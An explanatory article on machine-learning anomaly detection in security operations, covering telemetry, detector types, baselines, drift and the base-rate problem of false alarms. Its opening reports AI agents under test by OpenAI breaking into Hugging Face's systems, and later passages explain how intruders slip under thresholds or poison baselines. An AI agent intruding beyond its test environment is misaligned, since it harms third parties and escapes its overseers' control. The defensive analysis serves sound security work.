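# Machine-learning anomaly detection in security monitoring, and how well it catches intrusions run by AI agents

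## What do security teams watch, and what is an anomaly?

In July 2026, an anomaly detector at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, flagged an intrusion run by AI agents, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Anomaly detection means flagging activity that departs from a baseline, a learned description of what is normal for a person, machine or piece of software. A baseline might include the hours at which an employee logs in or the few databases that a billing program reads. Detectors analyse telemetry, the records that computers, networks and cloud services produce about what happens on them. When a detector finds something that may be wrong, it raises an alarm. In larger companies, a security operations centre (SOC), a team that often works in shifts, watches the alarms and responds to them.

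An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model picks a step, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The agents that got into Hugging Face were models that OpenAI was testing in an environment with tools such as a command shell, Python and a web browser. In an agent-run intrusion, agents choose and carry out most of the steps. Defenders have the same telemetry whether the intruder is an agent or a person.

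### One event, from record to response

Companies keep the passwords and access keys that their software needs in a central store, so that programmers do not have to write them into the code. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the store is Secrets Manager, and a program fetches a database password from it with a call named GetSecretValue. The program makes the call under a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. An intruder who has taken over the machine on which the program runs can make the same call with the machine's permissions, and Secrets Manager will return the password.

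Whenever someone retrieves a secret, AWS writes an entry in CloudTrail, its log of calls to the cloud. The entry includes the account, the name of the call, the network address it came from, the client program that made it and whether it succeeded, but not the reason for the call.

The entry then goes to a SIEM, the system that gathers telemetry from many sources, runs detection rules on it and raises alarms. This collection takes time. According to AWS documentation quoted in an answer to *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures* on AWS's question forum, CloudTrail delivers its logs about five minutes after a call on average, but this time is not guaranteed and customers cannot shorten it.

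The SIEM checks the entry against a detection rule. Elastic, a company that sells such a system, publishes a rule for this case called *First Time Seen AWS Secret Value Accessed in Secrets Manager*. Every five minutes, the rule searches the last six minutes of records and raises an alarm if an account has retrieved a secret for the first time. With the delivery delay, the alarm may come about ten minutes after the theft. It has medium severity and a risk score of 47 out of 100, so analysts in a busy SOC will deal with other work first.

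Someone then has to do triage, which means deciding which alarms to investigate and how urgently. Elastic suggests that the analyst check which applications should be using the account, whether the network address belongs to one of the company's own machines and that machine is behaving normally, and whether the account has set off other alarms in the past 48 hours. It also recommends asking the account's owner, which is sensible but can be slow outside working hours. If the answers suggest an intrusion, the team disables or limits the account, replaces any secrets the intruder may have seen, looks for new accounts the intruder may have created, and works out what else the account touched.

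Ordinary work also triggers this rule, such as when a newly installed program reads its first secret, or when an old program does so after an engineer moves it to a new account. Elastic recommends adding exceptions, preferably ones that combine a client program with a network address. These reduce the alarms, but they also cover an intruder who has taken over the machine at that address and uses the same client, which is close to the case the rule is meant to catch. A later version of the rule also skips calls from clients that identify themselves as web browsers, but an intruder can fake this because the client supplies its own name.

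### What each kind of telemetry shows

The stolen password leaves its clearest trace in one kind of telemetry and faint traces, or none, in the others.

| Telemetry | What it shows | What it misses | Trace of the stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Programs starting, files changing and connections opening on one machine | Machines without the recording software | An unfamiliar process that contacts the cloud |
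| Network | Which machines exchange data, when and how much | The content of encrypted traffic, and anything that stays inside one machine | One more encrypted connection to AWS |
| Identity | Logins, failed passwords, new accounts, changed permissions | Whether the holder of a valid password is its owner | Often none, since the machine already had its permissions |
| Cloud control plane | Calls that create machines, change permissions or fetch secrets | Calls that the customer has not chosen to record | The GetSecretValue entry |
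| Application | What users do inside a company's own software | Whatever the developers did not think to log | Perhaps the odd request that let the intruder in |

Few companies can afford to keep everything, so the order in which they connect these sources matters. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner governments, starts with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records activity and can block it. Network devices come next, then the servers that manage logins in a Microsoft network, though the agency calls this order loose. The preference for endpoints makes sense because an intruder's commands run there, but it also makes EDR an obvious target. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists uninstalling or disabling security software as one way intruders avoid detection.

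Cloud telemetry often has gaps because some logs are off by default or cost extra. AWS distinguishes management events from data events, which are operations on or inside a resource, such as reading a stored file. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that data events are often high in volume, cost extra, and are not recorded by CloudTrail by default. Reading a secret counts as a management event on AWS, but Google Cloud's *Secret Manager Audit Logging* lists reading a secret's value under "Data Access" logs. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says these are off by default for everything except some services of BigQuery, its data-analysis product. Adding a secret is logged under a different category, which customers cannot turn off. So under Google's default settings, an intruder could read every stored secret without leaving an audit log entry for a detector to flag, although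 adding a secret would leave one.

Application logs have no common format because each company's software is different, so vendors can seldom supply ready-made rules for them. But they may be the only place where an attack through the company's product looks unusual, for example because a dataset contains code where there should be numbers.

### The steps of an attack

Reading a secret is usually an intermediate step in an attack chain, the sequence from an intruder's first entry to their goal. The usual names for these steps come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The version in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) groups 222 techniques used against company networks under 15 tactics, which are the intruder's immediate aims.

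In the order MITRE lists the tactics, the intruder first researches the target and prepares servers, accounts and tools. Both happen largely outside the target's own systems, so the target has little telemetry on them. The intruder then gets in, runs code, arranges a way back in and gains higher permissions. Next the intruder steals passwords and keys (the secret read belongs here), looks for what else is connected, and spreads from one machine or account to others, which is called lateral movement. After that the intruder gathers data, keeps a channel open for sending commands to the captured machines, and copies the data out or does damage. Two more tactics, staying hidden and breaking the defences, can come in at any point. MITRE treated these two as one tactic until April 2026.

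Real intruders skip and repeat steps. At Hugging Face, the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing machine, then took control of the underlying node, stole credentials and reached several internal clusters.

An attack chain of six or seven steps helps the defender because the intruder can leave a trace at each step. But the traces are usually weak. A program might read a secret, an account might log in to a machine it has not used before, or a machine might send out more data than it did last week, and each of these events has many innocent explanations. Linking such signals because they may belong to one attack is called correlation. An analyst does this by hand when looking up an account's other alarms from the past 48 hours.

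### Signatures and anomalies

Detectors work in two basic ways. Signature detection looks for activity that matches a written rule or pattern for a known attack. Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline, so it doesn't need a description of the attack.

Signatures are the older commercial technology. Snort, a program that matches network traffic against written patterns, dates from 1998 and still serves as an engine in Cisco's firewalls (Feng and Sakurai, 2025, *Network Intrusion Detection*). Feng and Sakurai report that signatures have high accuracy and few false alarms against known threats, but they also list many weaknesses. A signature cannot match an attack that nobody has described yet, and intruders can encrypt or re-encode what they send so that the pattern no longer appears. Someone has to keep writing and testing new rules. Because each rule matches an isolated pattern,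 an attack can get through if each of its stages looks harmless on its own. Feng and Sakurai also note that harmless traffic that resembles a pattern raises false alarms, so the low false-alarm rate depends on how specific the pattern is.

The secret read shows the difference most clearly, because vendors sell both methods for it. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, raises one alarm when calls come from a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that both security testers and attackers use, and another when someone uses an access key that Amazon already believes to be compromised. Both alarms depend on matching something known in advance. For the secret read itself, AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes a machine-learning model that evaluates every call in the account and tracks factors such as who made it, from where, and which call it was. By default, AWS rates the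 compromised-key alarm as high severity and the anomalous read as medium, which is fair because the key is stronger evidence of an intrusion. An example in AWS's *Detect threats with Amazon GuardDuty* has one account that normally reads secrets through a Java program. A second account then starts fetching them, some in batches, from a command line outside the company's private network. None of this is forbidden on its own, but the combination is unusual for this company, so the model can flag it.

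Many rules fall between written rules and anomaly detection. Elastic's first-time rule is a written rule, but it compares each read with past reads, so it is in effect a very simple anomaly detector whose baseline is a list of accounts. Elastic's *AWS Secrets Manager Rapid Secrets Retrieval* instead uses a fixed threshold and raises an alarm when one account reads 20 or more different secrets within a short time. A thief can avoid the threshold by reading only 19 secrets in that time, or avoid the first-time rule by using an account that reads secrets every day. A learned model may catch the theft in either case if something else about the reads is unusual.

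In principle, anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has seen before if the attack changes something that the telemetry records and the baseline covers. It therefore misses intruders who use a stolen account only for its usual activity.

The idea goes back to 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote in a report for a classified customer that audit records, the telemetry of the day, could identify misuse of a computer. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, traces the idea from that report to a prototype that the US Navy funded in 1985 at the research institute SRI, and to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, published in 1986 and in a journal version in 1987. Denning assumed that someone who exploits a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in the records can reveal the break-in. Her model keeps a statistical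 profile of how each user normally uses each program or file and reports departures from it. Someone guessing passwords would produce too many failed logins, and someone on a stolen account might log in at a strange hour and spend the session browsing directories instead of editing files as the real owner would.

The assumption can fail in two ways. First, intruders can use a system's own administrative tools and valid passwords, a practice called living off the land, so that little of their activity looks unusual to a detector. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate uses such intruders as its case study because they are so difficult to detect. Second, legitimate users depart from a baseline when they change jobs, travel or install new software.

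### Counting a detector's mistakes

Each direction of failure has its own measure. Take an invented detector that judges 1,000 secret reads, of which 20 are thefts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless read | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms triggered by real attacks, here 15 of 64, or about 23%.

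People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. This detector's 49 false alarms give it a false-positive rate of 5%, but they make up 77% of its alarms. A vendor can truthfully advertise the 5% even though most of the alarms an analyst checks are false. The gap between the two figures widens when thefts are rarer than one read in fifty, as they nearly always are. Recall is the hardest of these numbers to measure in practice. An analyst can check every alarm and count how many were real, but the five missed thefts are among the 936 reads that raised no alarm, which nobody had a reason to check.

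## How does a machine-learning detector decide that something is unusual?

A machine-learning detector scores each event or batch of events by how far it departs from a baseline, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The baseline can describe an average, a usual combination of measurements, the usual order of log entries, or the usual chain of cause and effect on a machine. A theft that departs from one of these baselines may look ordinary against the others.

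### Averages and spread

Suppose the service account of a billing program reads 40 secrets on an average day, with a standard deviation of 8, so that on most days the count is between 32 and 48. One day the count is 72, because an intruder on the program's machine has made 32 reads of their own. The simplest detector subtracts the average from the day's count and divides by the standard deviation:

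z = (72 − 40) / 8 = 4

If the counts followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, one this high would occur by chance about once in 86 years. But they may not, since a program may read extra secrets at the end of each month or whenever it restarts. If we don't know the distribution's shape, we can conclude from the average and standard deviation only that a count this high occurs on at most one day in 17, or almost twice a month.

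Commercial products therefore try to learn the regular patterns. Elastic's *Anomaly score explanation* describes a detector that divides time into intervals, called buckets, and evaluates one summary value for each, such as a count. According to Elastic, the software learns daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles, so it can allow for a month-end peak once it has enough months of data. It then estimates how probable the value was and converts that probability into a score from 0 to 100.

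Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, builds a baseline for each account from the account's own past activity, similar accounts and the whole organisation. One of its detectors looks for first-time or unusually frequent access to secrets and encryption keys on AWS, and scores the deviation between 0 and 1.

Sentinel also attaches yes-or-no findings to events, such as whether the account has done this before, whether the volume is unusual, and whether the call came through an internet provider that the company seldom uses. Microsoft advises customers to look for several of these at once. In the billing example, only the volume would be unusual, because the intruder works from the program's own machine, through the usual provider, on an account that reads secrets every day.

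Someone also has to choose the threshold. At 3 standard deviations, the billing account triggers an alarm above 64 reads, so a thief who takes 20 secrets on an average day brings the total to 60 (z = 2.5) and goes undetected. A threshold of 2 would catch this thief. But even with normally distributed counts, the account would cross it by chance on about eight days a year, and a large company may have thousands of such accounts. For some Sentinel detectors, Microsoft lets customers test a new threshold before putting it into production.

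### Unusual combinations

A z-score covers one number at a time, while outlier methods compare whole rows of numbers and look for rows that lie far from the rest. A row might hold one account's activity for a day: how many times it read a secret, how many different secrets it read, how many network addresses it used and how many hours it was active.

A common choice is the isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008. The program takes a random sample of rows, picks a column at random, and splits the rows at a random value in that column. It keeps splitting the parts until each row is alone, then repeats the whole process with many other samples. A row far from the others usually ends up alone after few splits. The score is

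s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits that the row needed and c is the number one would expect for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 rows. If the day of the theft needs 5 splits on average, it scores 0.71, while an ordinary day that needs 12 scores 0.44.

The threshold often comes from a guess about how common anomalies are. If an analyst tells the program to flag the most unusual 1% of rows, it will do so even in a month without an attack. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026), which presents a software framework for comparing detectors, criticises some research procedures for similarly assuming that an attack is present when they separate suspicious items from the rest.

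Outlier methods can also work on text if another model first turns it into numbers. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, re-ran an earlier detector called AIRTAG, which uses a small language model to compress each log entry into 128 numbers. A second model draws a boundary around the harmless entries and scores each new entry by its distance from that boundary. AIRTAG worked well on short, carefully prepared entries but much less well on long raw ones, probably because 128 numbers leave little room for one suspicious detail in a long message.

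Another way to find unusual combinations is to use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then estimates the original from them. It is trained to make this estimate as accurate as possible for normal data, so it comes to rely on the regularities in that data. The score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the estimates.

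Suppose the billing program normally opens one database connection for each secret it reads. Measured in standard deviations from their averages, the counts of secrets read and connections opened are (4, 4) on a busy but harmless day. On the day of the theft they are (4, 0), because the intruder collected the secrets without using them. A simple autoencoder compresses each pair into one number. Since the two counts have always risen and fallen together, it can reconstruct only pairs of equal numbers. It reconstructs (4, 4) exactly, but the closest it can get to (4, 0) is (2, 2), an error of (4 − 2)² + (0 − 2)² = 8.

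The z-score for secret reads is 4 on both days, so the autoencoder has removed a false alarm. But if the thief had opened one database connection with each stolen password, the day would have been (4, 4) and the error would have been zero.

Developers usually set the threshold using harmless data that they kept out of training. In PIDSMaker, for instance, the settings for a detector called Orthrus use the largest error in that data as the threshold. This is simple, but one strange harmless event can raise the threshold for everything that follows.

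Newer autoencoders can process log text directly. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. The autoencoder picks out periods that may contain an attack, and a large language model then examines only those.

### The order of log entries

Sequence models use the order of events, which a daily count leaves out. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treated a log as a kind of language. A program writes its log according to rules in its code, so the entries come in a limited number of orders, much as words do in a sentence.

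DeepLog first strips the changing values out of each entry. "Took 0.61 seconds to build instance" becomes "Took * seconds to build instance", and every entry of this type gets the same label. A neural network then reads a short run of labels and gives each possible next label a probability. It trains on logs from normal operation by reducing the surprise of the label that came next, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it had given that label. For the billing program, a trained model might give these probabilities after a secret read:

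| Next log entry | Probability p | Surprise, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The program connects to the database | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| It reads another secret | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| The database connection fails | 0.0195 | 3.9 |
| It lists all the secrets in the store | 0.0005 | 7.6 |

DeepLog uses surprise in training but rank to raise alarms. It sorts the possible next entries by probability and raises an alarm if the actual entry is not among the top few, a number the operator chooses. If that number is three, a thief who first lists the store's contents sets off an alarm, but a thief who already knows the names of the secrets can read 32 of them in a row without setting one off, because another read is always the second most likely entry.

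DeepLog also checks the values that it stripped out, including the time since the previous entry. It uses a separate network for each type of entry to predict these values. Du and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to each network's errors on held-back normal data, and DeepLog flags an entry if its error falls outside a chosen confidence interval. If the 32 reads arrive a few milliseconds apart, this check may catch them.

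*DeepLog*'s successors have moved towards pretrained language models. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) lists three examples. LogBERT learns by filling in hidden parts of a log. LAnoBERT and NeuralLog read log text without first sorting it into types, which avoids sorting mistakes when a software update changes the wording of a message.

CAPTAIN, which Otsu and colleagues published in July 2026, uses surprise for the alarm as well as for training. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on each machine, reads a log entry piece by piece, along with a compressed summary of recent entries. The score is the perplexity of the entry:

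perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln qₜ)

Here T is the number of pieces in the entry, and qₜ is the probability the model assigned to piece t based on the pieces before it. CAPTAIN flags an entry whose perplexity is above the threshold. The same formula also works for whole entries in the billing example. The 32 extra reads have an average surprise of 3.5 and therefore a perplexity of about 33, as if each read had been one of 33 equally likely entries. A run of normal connections has a perplexity close to 1.

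Because the traces of an attack often come close together, Otsu and colleagues also average each score with its neighbours, so that one odd entry counts for less while a sustained run still stands out. The averaging improved results on all ten of their test sets. More context did not always help, and one earlier entry worked better than five or nine. They measured performance across all possible thresholds, so a company using CAPTAIN would still have to choose one.

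A sequence model can miss the theft if the intruder's reads follow the usual order. If a database connection follows each of the 72 reads, every entry is among the most likely ones, and the model keeps no daily total that would show the unusual number of reads.

### Cause and effect

A provenance graph records what caused what on a machine. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Its edges are interactions between them, such as one process starting another or writing to a file, and each edge has a type and a time. Software builds the graph from low-level events that the operating system logs, and the graph can grow to millions of nodes.

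On an ordinary day, a scheduler starts the billing program, which reads its settings file and connects to Secrets Manager and the database. On the day of the theft, the billing program also writes a new file to a temporary folder and starts a command shell. The shell runs the file, and the resulting process connects to Secrets Manager and then to an address outside the company. A short path in the graph connects these events, even though they may be thousands of lines apart in the log.

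*Kairos* (2023) describes one way to score such a graph. For each new edge, a neural network uses the history of the two nodes it connects, and of their neighbours, to predict which of nine types the edge will be. As with log entries, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual type. If the billing program starts another process and the network had given that type of edge a probability of 0.002, the edge scores 6.2.

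Kairos processes the graph in time windows and sets a cutoff for each window at 1.5 standard deviations above the average score. It treats a node as suspicious if the node is rare and touches an edge that scores above the cutoff. It measures rarity as ln(N / (n + 1)), where N is the total number of windows and n is the number containing the node. Over two weeks of 15-minute windows, a process that has never appeared before scores 7.2, and one that appears in every window scores about 0.

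Kairos then links windows that share a suspicious node and multiplies their scores, so three windows that each score 4 have a combined score of 64. This helps catch slow intruders, because the steps of one attack often share a node and unrelated anomalies rarely do. The threshold for the combined score comes from harmless data kept out of training.

The graph also misses some activity. Endpoint telemetry includes the connections to Secrets Manager, but encryption hides how many secrets were retrieved, so the theft of 2 secrets would look much like the theft of 32. If the intruder copies the account's credentials and reads the secrets from another machine, those reads leave no edges on the billing machine.

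A detector's results also depend on what it learns to predict. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five provenance detectors on logs from customers of two commercial security services. In one attack, the intruders mined cryptocurrency on hacked cloud machines and encoded their commands to hide what they did. NodLink, a detector that looks at the text of commands, found most of the malicious processes because encoded commands were rare on that machine. The other four, which rely more on the shape of the provenance graph, did much worse. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) describes a detector that tries to avoid depending on one view by scoring each process, file or connection on seven kinds of anomaly and combining the scores by vote.

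### Training without examples of attacks

Supervised training uses events that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, and the model learns to tell them apart. In unsupervised training, the model learns what is typical from unlabelled records. Most of the neural detectors above use self-supervised training, in which the right answers come from the data itself, such as the next log entry or the type of the next edge. Someone still has to pick a training period that was probably free of attacks, which is a rough form of labelling.

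Feng and Sakurai describe many supervised detectors for network traffic, including some that sort attacks by type. Supervised detectors suit attacks that resemble the labelled examples they were trained on. Du and colleagues avoided this approach because they wanted to detect unknown kinds of anomaly.

Labelled attacks are also scarce. Sun and colleagues mention a widely used test set with more than 800,000 nodes, of which fewer than 50 are malicious. A model that labelled every node harmless would be more than 99.99% accurate but would miss every malicious node.

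Real attacks are hard to label because someone has to find them first. To build their test data, Xiao and colleagues ran a rule-based detector on customers' logs, investigated its alarms by hand and chose representative attacks. They then marked events as malicious if they involved file or process names from those attacks. This is a sensible way to search many logs, but it favours attacks that set off at least one written rule and can miss steps that used ordinary programs.

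Labels can also leak into a detector that is not supposed to use them. When Otsu and colleagues examined AIRTAG's files, they found that each log line still ended in a label showing whether it was malicious. A filter meant to reduce false alarms relied on those labels, which a real company's logs would not have, and it stopped working properly without them.

### When normal changes

Baselines go out of date as a company changes. In one weekend, for example, a migration can change how hundreds of accounts behave. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of each process's activity was new, meaning absent from the earlier logs. In a standard test set from 2018, over 96% of processes had less than a fifth new activity. On a real customer's machine, only about 65% did, and about a fifth of processes had entirely new activity. On another machine, whose activity changed daily, they trained five detectors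 on one day's activity and ran them on the following week's. Three of the detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items.

Detectors usually handle changes in normal behaviour by continuing to learn. Sentinel's models typically train on the previous 7 to 21 days, while the yes-or-no findings use windows of 7 to 180 days. When an analyst marks an alarm as false, DeepLog can learn from the correction without retraining from scratch. Elastic's models adjust continuously, and the company describes a trade-off between fitting the model to anomalous periods and failing to learn new normal behaviour. Continuous learning is difficult because a lasting change in the data may come from either a new project or an intruder.

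An attack can quickly become part of the baseline, as the billing account shows. Suppose the detector uses the previous 21 days, the threshold is 3, and the intruder takes 32 secrets every day. On the first day z is 4 and the detector raises an alarm. If nobody acts and that day enters the baseline, the average rises to 41.5 and the standard deviation to 10.4, so 72 reads on the second day give a z-score of 2.9 and no alarm. After a week of theft, z is down to 1.3. With a 180-day window, z would still be about 3.1 after a week, but the detector would also take months to adapt to a legitimate change. A team can reduce the problem by keeping flagged days out of the baseline until someone has investigated them, but this doesn't help with thefts that never raised an alarm.

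An intruder may also already be active when the detector starts training. *Kairos*, like most work on anomaly detection, assumes that this is not the case. Xiao and colleagues found a case where it was, in which an information thief had been on a customer's machine since before anyone collected its logs. They trained the five detectors on four days of these logs, including the theft, and tested them on another day. Four did about as well as guessing. NodLink still flagged most of the malicious processes, because the thief's activity was rare enough to remain unusual even in the training data.

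It is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the contaminated training data. When the researchers trained the detectors on data from a clean test machine instead, the results were still poor, and NodLink's got much worse, because ordinary activity on the customer's machine now looked strange too.

### What companies run

Commercial products mostly use simple methods, according to vendors' documentation. Many of Microsoft Sentinel's customisable detectors compare a count, such as failed logins per account or downloads per user, with its recent history. Another looks for unusual sequences of operations in Microsoft's cloud, so commercial products also make some use of the order of events. Microsoft describes these detectors' inputs and training periods but seldom their formulas, so outsiders can't easily compare them with published research.

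Microsoft tells customers to use the scores to decide what to investigate first, not as the only trigger for an alarm. Sentinel does not model every kind of AWS call, because there are too many. In March 2026 Microsoft withdrew two detectors for domain names that malware generates automatically, citing the low quality of their results.

Neural networks have been harder to use outside the laboratory. Feng and Sakurai report that neural detectors for network traffic still face serious problems in deployment after more than two decades of research. The evidence is stronger for learned provenance detectors, because researchers have rebuilt and tested them. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put eight leading systems into one framework and concluded that none was practical to deploy. Their own simple neural network matched or beat the more complicated systems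 on five of seven datasets and was fast enough to work in real time.

Some large companies use provenance graphs, as Sun and colleagues note, but a company can use a graph to trace an attack after an alarm without letting a neural network decide when to raise one. The research systems also need a lot of hardware. For PIDSMaker, Bilot and colleagues recommend at least 100 gigabytes of memory for the smallest datasets and 500 for the largest, and those datasets cover only a handful of machines.

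## Why are most alarms false?

Most alarms are false because attacks are rare. A detector judges so many harmless events that even a tiny error rate on them produces more alarms than the attacks do. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains this with a medical test. Suppose the test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess much higher because they overlook the base rate, the share of people who have the disease.

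### The base-rate calculation

For a detector, the base rate is the share of events that belong to an attack. Bayes' rule gives the precision, the share of alarms that are real:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day and 10 of them are malicious, so b is one in a million. A detector with perfect recall flags all 10. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless events, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and its precision is 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%.

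| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 | 50% |

The false-positive rate has to fall to about one in a million for half of the alarms to be real. Better recall can't help, because the detector in the table already catches every intrusion.

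Axelsson used a much smaller site with a few dozen users, a million records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. The base rate there is one in 50,000, which is 20 times higher. Even so, a detector with perfect recall needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall drops to 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records and intrusions would probably not increase as quickly.

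A false-alarm rate of one in a million is also hard to set. PIDSMaker's settings for Orthrus, for example, use the highest score in a set of harmless data as the threshold. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) point out in *Where the Numbers Come From* that a new harmless item then has a 1 in (n + 1) chance of crossing the threshold, where n is the number of items in that set. A team would need about a million harmless items to reach one in a million, and normal behaviour would have to stay the same afterwards. When Moon and colleagues used only part of the harmless data to set one detector's threshold, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464 with the same model and test data.

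### Events, machines and incidents

Precision also depends on whether the detector classifies individual events or whole machines. Suppose the 10 million events come from 1,000 machines, with 10,000 events each, and all 10 malicious events belong to one intrusion on one machine. A detector that classifies each machine once a day makes 1,000 classifications, one of which concerns a real intrusion. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises about one false alarm a day alongside the real one, so its precision is about 50%.

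But an error rate of 0.1% is much harder to achieve for a machine's whole day than for a single event. Suppose the detector still judges events one by one, makes its errors independently, and flags a machine if any of that machine's events looks wrong. With an error rate of 0.1% per event, it would flag almost every machine every day. To flag only one harmless machine in 1,000, it would need an error rate of about one in ten million per event. So counting machines instead of events helps only if the detector judges more accurately by considering the day's events together.

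In practice, false alarms often share a cause, which makes the analyst's job easier. A new backup program may set off thousands of identical alarms, which an analyst can dismiss all at once. If the 10,000 false alarms have 50 causes and software groups them correctly, the analyst has 51 incidents to check, one of them real. This raises precision from 0.1% to 2%.

Recall improves too, because an intrusion with ten malicious events gives the detector ten chances to raise an alarm. A detector that catches only 30% of malicious events would still catch 97% of such intrusions if the chances were independent. Axelsson conceded a similar point about anomaly detection, noting that someone using a stolen account may leave many unusual records instead of a few. The base-rate argument is therefore strongest against detectors that raise an alarm for each suspicious event.

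Researchers can also choose a unit that makes a detector look better than it is. ThreaTrace, a provenance detector, has a reported precision of 94% on one standard dataset. Moon and colleagues found that only seven of its 994 alarms, or 0.7%, were for anything on its own list of attack items. The scoring method counts every listed item within two steps of an alarm as detected, and ignores false alarms that are equally close to a listed item. Some credit for near misses is reasonable, since an analyst might find the attack from there, but the 94% doesn't measure how many of the analyst's alarms would be correct.

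### What a 99% accuracy leaves out

A published accuracy of 99% is a poor guide to precision. At the company with 10 million events, a detector that is right about 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless events raises about 100,000 false alarms a day. On a test set where half the events are attacks, the same detector has a precision of 99%.

Real test sets often contain this many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal AI agents. In the test sets that mixed harmless and bad samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

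Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors themselves. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session about 88% of the time. AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so it can be high even when attacks are rare. When 2% of sessions were attacks, this detector's precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. If half the sessions were attacks, the same error rates would give a precision of about 80%.

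Precision also depends on the proportion of harmless sessions that resemble attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only this proportion, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A company therefore can't work out its own precision from a published false-positive rate, even if it knows how often it is attacked.

### Correct alarms about harmless activity

So far, "false" has meant any alarm without an attack behind it, but analysts distinguish benign triggers, which are correct alarms about harmless activity, from other false alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 SOC staff for *99% False Positives*. The figure in the title was one interviewee's estimate, and it mostly referred to benign triggers.

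For example, a signature for outdated versions of Java correctly finds them throughout a company that has decided to keep them. By contrast, one customer of a monitoring service sold a product called a "drop table", and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. A better signature would prevent the "drop table" alarms but not the Java ones.

Benign triggers are especially common in anomaly detection, because unusual activity is often legitimate. For example, when an engineer moves a billing program to a new account, the program's first attempt to read a secret with that account is unusual. A better baseline may not help, because the analyst needs to know about the move. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of strange network traffic from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the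 networking team at the next desks could not explain the traffic.

The best measurement of how often this happens comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They studied network alarms at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, whose SOC has nine members. From 2018 to 2022, the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 of these alarms a day. For the last 20 months, Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alarms by cause:

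| Cause | Share of alarms |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Security testers hired by the centre set off 2.7 million of the benign triggers, and failures in the logging system caused another 2.6 million. The detectors' own errors are in the unknown group, so they caused at most about a quarter of the alarms.

The 0.01% also depends on whether alarms or incidents are counted. It represents 1,114 alarms, of which 1,101 came from a single hacked database server, but there were only three successful attacks in the period. The centre has an unusually open network, and the data exclude alarms from endpoints, so the percentages may not apply to an ordinary company.

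### How many alarms a team can read

Alarm volumes vary too much for one figure to describe a typical SOC. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of the costs of using language models in security, found no standard benchmark. It cites a median of about 100 alarms a day, but also reports of well over 10,000. The count depends partly on how a team sets up its tools. For *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues recorded a company's servers for a week. One tool on 44 machines raised 15,060 alarms. About 1,900 came from an attack the researchers had simulated, and the rest came from ordinary work.

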